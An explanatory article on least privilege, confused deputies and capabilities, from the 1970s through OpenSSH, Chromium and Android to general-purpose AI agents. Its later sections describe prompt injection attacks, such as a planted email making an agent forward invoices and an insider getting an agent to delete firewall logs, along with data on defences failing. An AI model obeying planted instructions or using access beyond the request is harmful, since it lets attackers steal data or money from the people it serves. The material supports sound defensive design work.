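# Least privilege and single-function components for general-purpose AI agents

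## What do least privilege and single-function design mean?

Least privilege is a computer security rule that a program or user gets only the access that the job at hand requires. Single-function design means building a system from components that each do one defined job through a fixed interface and have access for that job only. The rule took shape in the 1970s, when many people shared one large machine and its operators had to keep each user out of the others' files. General-purpose AI agents, in which a language model operates other software to carry out many kinds of task set in ordinary language, have renewed interest in the rule. An agent that handles someone's email, travel and source code tends to hold the permissions for all of that work at once, so an attacker who takes control of it while it is processing an email can also use its access to the code.

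### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to do the job. They reasoned that a mistake does less damage in a program that has access to little, and that if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. Security engineers now use "blast radius" to mean everything an attacker could read, change or destroy through a component.

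Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the paper, and four of its neighbours bear directly on it. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective machinery small and simple, so that people can test it. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless someone has granted it; a forgotten rule then locks out a legitimate user, who will complain, and does not let in an intruder, who will not. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and not just one check at the door. Separation of privilege means that a sensitive action needs two independent approvals, as a safe-deposit box needs two keys. (The name is unfortunately close to privilege separation, the later practice of dividing a program so that the part exposed to attackers does not hold the access, with the remote-login program OpenSSH as the best-known case.)

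Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had failed to thrive. This matters because a narrow permission protects nothing if the system does not check it, and nobody can tell whether the check works if its code has grown too large.

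### Function, permission and reach

A component can be narrow in what it does, in what it may access directly, or in what it can reach through other programs. People often confuse these kinds of narrowness, but a component can easily have one without the others.

Giving a program a single job does not make it safe, because it may still have far more access than the job requires. Someone also has to limit its access to match. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) illustrated this in *The Structure of Authority* with the card game Solitaire, which only needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and write the score to one file. On the Windows, Unix and Macintosh systems of the time, the game ran with all of its user's permissions. It could delete any of the user's files, scan the user's mail or install a back door, and an attacker who exploited a bug in the game could do the same.

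A script interpreter that can run any program might have permission only to send requests to a maintenance service, which deletes and restores files for anyone who asks. Through that service, the interpreter can still destroy every file on the machine, and an audit that listed only permissions would miss this. Miller and his co-authors use "permission" for the direct right and "authority" more broadly, to include what a program can bring about through the permitted actions of others. They found it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "privilege", and argued that anyone who wants to know their exposure to attack has to look at authority.

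A computer with no network connection can be isolated without following least privilege or single-function design. One program on it may do every job and have administrator rights over every file, but an attacker who hijacks that program still can't reach anything outside the computer.

Isolated programs are not much use. A version of Solitaire locked inside a web page, with almost no authority, could not even offer to save the score. The usual compromise is a sandbox, which gives a program a fixed list of permissions when it starts. Miller and colleagues objected that nobody knows the right list in advance, because what a program needs changes as it runs. They also objected that asking the user each time produces too many dialog boxes. They wanted programs to get authority "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case".

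How much authority a program needs depends partly on how it receives its instructions. For example, the Unix commands `cp` and `cat` can both copy the file foo.txt into bar.txt. With `cp`, the command shell passes along the two names as strings, and `cp` opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the files and passes `cat` the open connections, so `cat` needs only the right to read one file and write to the other. `cat` can work with less authority because open connections to the specific files include the authority to use them, which names alone do not. In practice, Unix gives both commands all of the user's access anyway.

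### The compiler and the billing file

`cp` relies on ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Semgrep, a security firm, credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble in its essay *Security Like It's 1977*. *Capability Myths Demolished* compares ambient authority to doors that have no keys and open by themselves if the person walking up is worthy. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it presents no credential for that request. The operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

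*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare's engineers had it write usage statistics for language features to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

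A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler held a license for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found that none of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to want them there. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX had not existed when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared. Meanwhile, the operating system's general rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen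 "ands" and "ors".

Least privilege would have reduced the damage in Hardy's incident without removing the fault. In his version, the compiler needed to write to STAT but not to BILL, though retellings often simplify the story so that the compiler writes the bills itself. If the engineers had licensed it to write only to STAT, the billing records would have been safe. But a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics.

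Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the license from Tymshare. The compiler could not indicate which one a given request relied on. A "confused deputy" is a program like this, with legitimate access that someone with less access tricks it into misusing. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

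Hardy's answer was the capability, an idea that the software blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Most systems attach an access control list to each file, naming the accounts that may use it. With capabilities, the program itself holds the permission. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. A capability therefore both identifies the object and conveys the right to use it.

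If the Tymshare system had used capabilities, the engineers would have given the compiler a capability for STAT when they installed it. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file along with the command. The compiler would use the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer who wasn't allowed to write to BILL would have no capability for it to pass, and couldn't get the compiler to write there just by naming the file.

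Capabilities also suit least privilege because they can give every running copy of a program its own set of rights. Access control lists in practice name user accounts, so two programs started by the same person count as the same party. For that reason, Miller and colleagues judged least privilege infeasible on the ordinary Unix and Windows NT file permissions of 2003. Rights granted through capabilities can also be revoked. The owner of a resource can hand out a capability for a small go-between program that forwards requests to the resource, and later stop the forwarding, which leaves the holder with a capability that no longer works.

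None of this guarantees that a deputy can't be confused. A program that tries every key it holds until one fits has the same problem as the compiler. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they believed to be the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in a programming language. They showed that capabilities stop the compiler case but not attacks in which the adversary designates the target only implicitly. For example, an attacker might hand over no capability at all, just a value that the program uses to work out which of its own capabilities to use. Language restrictions that would prevent these attacks also made the language useless for nearly all practical purposes. They had better results from tracking where each value came from, an approach related to information-flow control.

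### What has to work for the rest to hold

Whichever scheme a system uses, some part of it has to check each access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main idea of Anderson's panel was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. The panel required any mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

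The panel then judged Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, against this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not apply while most of the operating system was running, including when it was acting on a user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software also contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

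Anderson's report also contains an early argument for narrow function. The panel thought that existing equipment could support a secure system for answering database queries if the machine did nothing else and users could not write programs on it. They saw no way to certify the security of machines open to general programming with the technology they had. They also warned that a hidden trap door in the underlying operating system would defeat the security of even the query system.

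That warning is about what engineers now call the trusted computing base. The US standards agency NIST defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce its security policy. "Trusted" here means that security depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy.

### Agents, tools and prompt injection

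A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot send an email or delete a file. To make an agent, a developer surrounds the model with ordinary code and gives the model descriptions of tools, which are operations such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the details to fill in. The code then carries out the operation with whatever passwords or access tokens the user or developer has supplied. It adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

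The developer's instructions, the user's request and every message or web page the agent retrieves all reach the model as text. Developers label each part and train models to treat them differently, but the labels don't constrain the model the way a memory boundary constrains a program. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

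Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. If the model complies, it produces a well-formed tool call to forward them. The agent is allowed to send mail, so the surrounding code sends the invoices. The attacker didn't have to steal a password or break into a server. As with Hardy's compiler, the authority and the target came from different parties, in this case the user and the attacker.

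Developers train models to ignore such lines, with partial success. If that training is the only safeguard, the model is part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can yet analyse and test a large language model as completely as Anderson's panel required. Least privilege is a simpler defence here. An agent that summarises mail needs permission to read it but not to send anything. Without permission to send, it could not have forwarded the invoices, whatever the stranger wrote, though the planted line could still have distorted the summary.

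## How well did separation work in ordinary software?

Engineers were splitting programs into separate parts to limit the damage from hijackings long before anyone built AI agents, and supporters of narrow AI components cite that record as evidence. Three studies, of a remote-login program, a web browser and an operating system, estimated how many known security flaws a split would have contained. The researchers in each study had a stake in the design they were judging.

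### OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over the internet. Its server program accepts data from anyone who connects, before it knows who they are. It also needs the powers of the Unix superuser, the account that can do anything on the machine, because it proves the server's identity with a secret key and then starts a session under the right user's account. In the original design, one process did all of this for each connection, so a bug in any part of it could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

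*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting that process in two. A child process handles all the network traffic, runs under an otherwise unused account, and can access only an empty directory. A second process, the monitor, keeps the superuser's powers. The operating system prevents the child from accessing the monitor's memory, so an attacker who takes over the child can use those powers only through requests that the monitor can reject.

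Before login, the monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, in a fixed order. The child can request the numbers it needs to set up encryption once, and a signature that proves the server's identity once. It can then request a check of the user name, and after that a check of a password or key. If the child makes a request out of order, the monitor exits.

The child gets a signature but never the secret key that produces it. The monitor also checks the password itself, so a hijacked child can't fake a login. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with that user's rights. This child still can't create a terminal session, so the monitor opens one and passes it the open connection, much as the Unix shell does for `cat`.

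Provos and colleagues estimated the benefit by counting lines of code, in what they called a "back of the envelope" analysis. Including outside libraries, 67.7% of the lines ran without special privilege after the split. If bugs occur evenly throughout the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker the superuser's powers. The split required changing about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding roughly 3,000 new ones. Logging in took 0.774 seconds after the split, compared with 0.767 before.

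They also examined five flaws that had let attackers become superuser on earlier versions. Attackers could exploit three without logging in: an overflow in code that inspected network packets, a bug in the zlib compression library, and a mistake in one of the login methods. The other two required a valid account. The split would have contained all five, including some that nobody knew about when the team wrote it. The zlib bug shows why this is useful, because no audit of OpenSSH's own source code could have found it.

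Five flaws is a small sample, and the analysis assumed that the operating system was secure. A hijacked child process could still connect to other machines on the local network and exploit any that trusted the server's address. The OpenSSH developers nevertheless kept the design and later made it mandatory.

### Chromium

A browser constantly runs code written by strangers. Most browsers in 2008 did everything in one process, so a website that exploited a bug could often read the user's files or install software. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes how the open-source browser on which Google built Chrome divides the work between two parts. The rendering engine interprets web pages, runs their scripts and decodes their images inside a sandbox with very little access to the operating system. The browser kernel manages files, saved passwords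 and the network connection.

Image decoders have a history of security bugs, so the browser kernel doesn't decode images from the web, even to show a site's icon in its own window. Instead, it downloads the icon, sends it to the rendering engine and gets back a plain grid of pixels. When a user picks a file to upload, the browser kernel treats that choice as permission for the rendering engine to send that one file. This is close to the just-in-time authority that Miller and colleagues wanted, and it needs no extra dialog box.

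Barth and colleagues had no history of attacks on Chrome to study, so they used flaws from other browsers. They took all 129 security flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008, and worked out which part of Chromium each would have been in. The rendering engine would have contained 87 of them. Of the 54 most serious flaws, which let an attacker run any code, 38 would have been in the rendering engine, where the sandbox could limit the damage. The claim that the design mitigates about 70% of critical browser flaws comes from this last count.

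Another 11 of the serious flaws would have been in the browser kernel, and the researchers couldn't place the last five. Eight of the 11 kernel flaws came from passing badly checked input to the operating system. More sandboxing was unlikely to help with these, because the browser has to call the operating system at some point. The browser kernel was also large, with about 700,000 lines of code compared with a million in the rendering engine.

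"Mitigate" here also means only partial protection. The design protected the user's files, but an attacker who took over the rendering engine could still collect every website's cookies, which keep users logged in, and read every saved password. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The designers accepted these limits because stricter separation would have broken existing websites.

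Before Chrome's release, the team found a bug that let a malicious page use the browser's XML parser to request and read documents from elsewhere. The browser kernel blocked requests for files on the user's disk, but it allowed requests for pages from other websites. Chrome's engineers later set out to separate websites from each other too, a project Reis (2019) described in *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*.

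### Linux and microkernels

The kernel of an operating system is the code that has full control of the hardware. Linux puts its file systems, network code and device drivers in the kernel, which had about 26 million lines in 2018. A microkernel contains only the most basic functions, and the rest run as separate programs, each with the access it needs. The seL4 microkernel has about 9,000 lines, and its developers, who include Gernot Heiser, proved mathematically that the code is correct.

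Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 critical flaws on record for Linux as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system that was built on seL4 and had all of Linux's functions, running a bug-free application that needed the network, file storage and the display. Two of them separately judged how each flaw would affect this application, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify, leaving 112.

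| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 33 | 29% |
| No effect if the microkernel is proven correct | 12 | 11% |
| Loss of one service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| Same as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

Only 40% of the flaws would disappear. The figure people usually quote, 96%, covers all the flaws that would no longer be critical, including the 43 that would still let an attacker read or change data. Biggs and colleagues also assumed that the application was written to distrust the rest of the system, for example by encrypting everything it sends. They acknowledged that most existing applications don't do this. Heiser was less cautious in a blog post that Cog Systems reposted as *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), and called using systems like Linux in security-critical applications "professional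 malpractice".

One of the five flaws that a microkernel would not have helped with was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver has to use a shared hardware connection, and an attacker could use that connection to rewrite the phone's firmware, which runs before the kernel starts. So even with only the permissions its job required, the driver would have had what Miller and colleagues call authority over the whole phone.

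### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein started writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. He built it from separate processes running under several accounts, and boasted in the documentation about how little an intruder could do with some of those accounts. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Ten years later nobody had collected, so he raised the offer to $1,000.

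In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) attributed qmail's security record to its having very few bugs. He knew of four, none of them a security hole, in a program about half the size of Sendmail. He concluded that minimising privilege "didn't help at all", and he had come to think that the principle of least privilege was "fundamentally wrong".

Bernstein's main example was a small program that the Netscape browser used to look up the network addresses of websites. Other researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the disk, but a bug in it let an attacker take it over. The attacker could then make it return false addresses and steal the user's web connections without needing the disk, so the bug was still a security hole after the program was confined. Bernstein found the same problem in qmail, where an intruder who took over the part that sends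 outgoing mail couldn't take control of the machine but could steal or corrupt all of that mail.

Bernstein thought that developers should instead measure their progress by whether they wrote code with fewer bugs, wrote less code, and reduced the amount of trusted code. He counted code as untrusted only if it could not violate the user's security requirements no matter how badly it behaved. Taking a few permissions away from a program rarely achieves this, and he regarded it as a distraction from work that does.

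He did support isolation where it met this standard. For example, he described a sandbox for a program with a single function, converting JPEG images to bitmaps. The program can only read one image, write one bitmap and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who takes it over with a malicious image can choose what the bitmap looks like, but could have done that anyway by sending a different image. Bugs in the converter therefore don't matter for security.

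It works because the converter handles data from only one source at a time. A mail reader handles messages from many people, and if one message takes over the program, the operating system doesn't stop it from corrupting the others. By Bernstein's standard, the mail reader remains trusted code, however few permissions it has. The same is true of an AI agent that reads a whole mailbox, even if it can't send anything.

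OpenSSH does fairly well by this standard. Each connection has its own child process, so an attacker who hijacks one before logging in mostly gains control over their own traffic. The 2008 version of Chromium does badly, because one malicious page could steal the user's cookies for every other site. For Linux, the relevant figure would be the 40% of flaws that disappear, not the 96% that stop being critical.

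### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Chrome's developers wrote in Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of that size and complexity. Bernstein had heard of systems with half a million lines that people believed to be free of bugs, and hoped that this might scale. By 2019, according to Reis, Chrome had more than five million lines of C++. Fixing a bug doesn't protect everyone either, because many people keep using old versions of a browser after the developers have fixed it, as Reis, Barth and Pizano pointed out in *Browser Security*.

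A simpler reply is that less damage is better than more. In *Qmail retrospective*, the blogger bajamircea (2025) agreed with Bernstein that a bug still needs fixing, but saw an important difference between an attacker who crashes an online shop and one who steals its customers' card details.

I think both sides would accept most of these facts, and what they disagree about is how to spend limited effort.

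Bernstein believed that trimming permissions distracts from removing bugs, and none of the three studies measured whether it does. The experience with OpenSSH suggests that developers can do both. Splitting the program forced its developers to tidy up the interfaces between its parts, and only about a third of the code then needed the most intensive checking.

Bernstein's preferred remedy is hardly available for AI agents, because nobody can check a language model as thoroughly as ordinary code. His argument therefore supports keeping the model out of the trusted code, which is the aim of designs that split an agent in two or leave security checks to fixed code.

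### Excess permissions on Android

Security specialists designed all of these systems and decided what access each part should have. Android, the phone operating system, left that decision to ordinary app developers. Version 2.2 had 134 permissions, for things like using the camera or reading the contact list. Developers had to declare the ones their app needed, and users saw the list before installing the app.

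Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, built a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those required by the system functions it called. Android's documentation gave the requirements for only 78 functions, so the researchers tested the system and found 1,259 that needed a permission.

The tool flagged 323 of 900 apps, or about 36%, as having permissions they didn't need. The researchers checked its accuracy by hand on another 40 apps. The tool had flagged 18 of these, and 17 of those 18 did have unneeded permissions. More than half of the overprivileged apps had just one extra permission, and only 6% had more than four.

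Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to follow least privilege but made mistakes. Some confused permissions with similar names, copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Others didn't realise that an app can ask another app to do something without having the permission itself. Among the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture.

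These figures probably understate the excess access. The tool counted a permission as necessary if any code in the app might use it, even code that never ran. It also didn't check whether the app had a good reason to use the permission. It would not have flagged a game for copying the user's contacts, as long as the developer had declared the right permission.

Developers may also have requested some of the excess permissions deliberately. Android would not automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version, so developers had a reason to ask at the start for any they might want later.

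## Why is a general-purpose agent a privileged identity?

The unneeded permissions on Android came mostly from developers' mistakes. A general-purpose agent has unneeded permissions even if nobody makes a mistake, because it needs each permission for some task but only a few for its current task. Security teams call an account a privileged identity if someone could do serious damage by misusing its permissions. They usually have administrators in mind, but an AI office assistant can also become a privileged identity through a series of reasonable requests.

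### Twelve entitlements and five tasks

Suppose a company sets up an assistant for five kinds of task. Together, the tasks require twelve entitlements, which are permissions the company grants to the assistant's account.

| Task | Entitlements it needs | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the morning's mail | Read mailbox | 1 | 11 |
| Arrange a meeting | Read calendar, edit calendar, read contacts, send mail | 4 | 8 |
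| Pay a supplier's invoice | Read mailbox, read purchase records, make payments | 3 | 9 |
| Book a trip | Read calendar, fetch web pages, book travel | 3 | 9 |
| Write a customer report | Query customer database, read shared files, edit shared files | 3 | 9 |

The assistant holds the union of these sets, which contains twelve entitlements. Its excess on a task is the entitlements in the union that the task doesn't need. The five tasks need 2.8 entitlements on average, so the average excess is 9.2, or 77% of the total.

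Each new task adds to the excess entitlements the assistant holds while doing the old ones. Suppose the company adds a sixth task, updating staff records, which requires one entitlement to read those records and another to edit them. The excess while the assistant summarises mail then rises from 11 to 13, although that task hasn't changed.

An attacker can get in through whichever task is easiest to reach and then use whichever entitlement is most valuable. Anyone can send the company an email, so the mail summary is the obvious way in, and the assistant can make payments the whole time it is reading. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario of this kind. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email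 and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

This argument assumes the assistant keeps all its access all the time. A company could instead grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards, and much current work on agent security is about how to do that.

It also assumes that an entitlement is enough to complete an action. If a manager has to approve every payment, a hijacked assistant can only request one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the worst outcome it can produce before another independent decision, which describes the danger better than a list of permissions does. But an approval covers only one step. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customers' records and drafts replies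 to the customers. A person who checks each reply before it goes out can't undo the reading or stop the data from leaking by another route.

The table understates the problem in other ways. "Read mailbox" counts as one entitlement, even if the agent needs only the morning's mail. ASD mentions a calendar bot that can see all meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The counts also treat reading a calendar and making payments as equal, which they aren't. An agent that did five kinds of research on public web pages, with no access to anything private, might also have excess entitlements, but it would hardly be a privileged identity.

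### Checking permissions in advance

Felt and colleagues could find unneeded Android permissions because every app had code to analyse. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't work for agents. An Android app generally does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose permissions to match and anyone with the code can check them. An agent in effect writes a new program for every request, so there is "no fixed program to analyze".

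Their example is an agent that operates a web browser. The user asks it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The issue is in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The agent needs to open the issue's page and write in its comment box, and it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written a rule allowing only that access before the user made the request.

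Now the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs permission to comment, but it needs to read the discussion, and an attacker may have written part of it. The secure option is to wipe the agent's working memory and set its permissions from scratch, but then it loses what it had learned. Otherwise, something has to choose the new permissions while the model's input contains text that nobody has vetted.

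What the agent needs can also change during a task. The agent may find that issue 745 depends on another issue and decide to summarise both, which most users would appreciate. An agent following an attacker's planted instruction to open another page would look much the same. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

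NIST doesn't yet have an answer for how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put that question to companies and researchers in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

A general-purpose agent's permissions are harder to check than an app's because of its range of tasks, not because it uses a language model. If an agent only summarises mail and has only the tool for reading it, its permissions are about as easy to check as a mail app's. Even with a general-purpose agent, the tools are ordinary code, so a company can list everything the agent could reach before switching it on, but it can't tell which part of that list tomorrow's request will need. Google's *Focus on Agents* deals with this by treating least privilege as an upper bound on an agent's permissions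 and recommending that the agent's use of them also vary with each query.

### Whose access the agent uses

An agent can use the credentials of the person it works for, an account that serves many people, or an identity of its own.

An agent with the user's credentials can do whatever the user can, just as `cp` can on Unix. The company's access rules still apply to each person, so a junior employee's agent can't open files that the employee can't. But people can often reach things they never think of using. Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, pointed out in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent may use these too. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent did something, which is one reason OpenAI advises companies to treat agents' identities as distinct from employees'.

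If an agent serves a whole department, the company often gives it a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. This account needs every permission that any of the agent's users or tasks requires. An article by Wing Security in The Hacker News gives an example. A firm of about 1,000 people gave its marketing team an agent with broad access to customer data. A new employee, whose own access was deliberately limited, asked the agent to analyse why customers were leaving. The reply included sensitive details about specific customers that he could not have looked up himself. The article doesn't name the firm, and Wing Security sells monitoring for such agents, but the mechanism is plausible. The database checks the agent's permissions rather than the employee's, and the logs show the agent's account instead of his.

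The new employee had no bad intentions, so this is Hardy's problem without an attacker. A malicious employee could do more, as another of ASD's scenarios shows. An agent that installs software updates has permission to change files throughout the company's computers. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

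One fix is to refuse any request that the user could not carry out directly. The agent has to tell the systems it uses who is asking, and those systems have to check that the user has permission. Even then, an answer that combines many records may reveal more than any one of them. Booth and colleagues asked how to decide whether a user may see such an answer, and access rules for individual files don't settle that question.

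If an agent has its own identity, a company can give it less access than its users have, see what it did, and shut it off without locking anyone out. Scott thinks companies should trust agents less than the people the agents work for, even when those people are entitled to see everything involved. But a separate identity doesn't limit an agent's access by itself. In ASD's scenario, the procurement agent's trusted identity helped the attacker by making the fraudulent actions look legitimate in the logs.

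### Dangerous combinations

The number of excess entitlements is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose an assistant can read the mailbox, the calendar, the contacts, the shared files and the customer database, and shows its answers to the user as plain text. It has five of the twelve entitlements but no obvious way to get data to an attacker. An assistant that can read the mailbox and send mail has only two, but a stranger could email it an instruction to forward the user's password reset emails.

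In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named the three abilities that make this kind of theft possible. The agent can access private data, read content that an attacker could have written, and communicate with the outside world.

A mailbox provides the first two abilities at once. The third is easy to overlook because fetching a web page looks like reading, but the agent has to send a request to the website, and the address in that request can contain stolen data. Loading an image can leak data in the same way, and so can a link that the user clicks. The office assistant's entitlement to fetch web pages therefore provides both untrusted content and a way to send data out. If the assistant can also access almost anything private, it has all three abilities.

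A single tool can have all three abilities. Willison's example was GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read bug reports from the public, look into private code and publish proposed changes. He also worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, because it encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers. A supplier can prevent leaks in its own product, but it has little control over which other tools users combine it with.

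The trifecta only covers the theft of data, and a hijacked agent can also delete files or pay the wrong person. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adds these cases. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
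- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta applies this to an imaginary "Email-Bot" that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A developer could make it safer by letting it process messages only from trusted senders, running it in a test environment with no real data, letting it write only to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft. Restricting senders is weaker than it sounds, because a trusted friend can forward a message from someone else.

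Three of the office assistant's five tasks break the rule even when the assistant has only the access they need. To pay an invoice, it has to read mail from outside, look at purchase records and move money. To book a trip, it has to combine web pages with a private calendar and then buy something. To arrange a meeting, it needs private contacts, outgoing mail and a calendar that may contain invitations from strangers. In each case, least privilege would remove eight or nine other entitlements but leave the dangerous combination in place. For a similar travel assistant, Meta recommends that a person confirm every booking or payment, and that the assistant open only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself.

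An agent can also satisfy the Rule of Two and still have far too much access. A mail summariser that could read every file in the company but couldn't send or change anything would pass. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege for this reason, and warns that it doesn't cover excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes.

Willison, in *Prompt injection* (2025), liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He thought an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things could do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any system that matters, so an agent without it can only change things somewhere like a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's reading, but only if developers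 correctly decide which systems matter, and the rule doesn't help them decide.

### Deputies that can always be confused

Willison and Meta both assume that anyone who can add text to a model's input might be able to control the model. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defended this assumption for the Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

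In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a website form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He recommends that developers plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

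Capabilities would have fixed Hardy's compiler, because its code would always have used the right capability for each file. An agent could also have separate capabilities for the mailbox and the payment system, which would stop it from reaching anything else. But the model would still decide when to use each capability, and a stranger's email can influence that decision.

David C's argument isn't a proof, and better training could make successful attacks rarer, but the evidence from late 2025 was discouraging. Willison described a test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks by Nasr, Carlini and twelve other researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of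 the time against most of the defences. Even a much lower rate might not be enough protection. Christodorescu and colleagues pointed out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can look for the remaining 1%.

David C also endorsed a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes to the company can't make payments or search its files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while reading the stranger's message.

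Taken literally, this rule is very strict. The stranger can't read the user's other mail, so the assistant couldn't look up an earlier conversation to explain the message. Bernstein's image converter could follow the rule easily, but much of an office assistant's value comes from combining sources.

### Comparison with an employee

An office manager might well have all twelve entitlements, and companies don't usually consider that an urgent problem, even though people also fall for forged invoices. Why is an agent with the same access more dangerous?

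A general-purpose agent is a privileged identity partly because of its speed and scale. A hijacked agent could make a long series of payments before anyone looked at the first. One agent may also work for a whole department. A planted message that hijacks one copy of an agent will probably hijack others that use the same model, whereas a fraudster who tries to deceive fifty employees will find some of them suspicious.

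Employees also accumulate access gradually as they change jobs or join temporary projects, but security teams know how to look for this. Scott considers agents a different problem because one agent may act for several people with different permissions, and it may create another agent to do part of the work. Nobody decided what that second agent could access when the company deployed the first.

Agents can also be easier to persuade than people, and they don't face social consequences for abusing someone's trust. Willison would let a trusted friend use his browser while he was logged in to his accounts because the friend would face those consequences.

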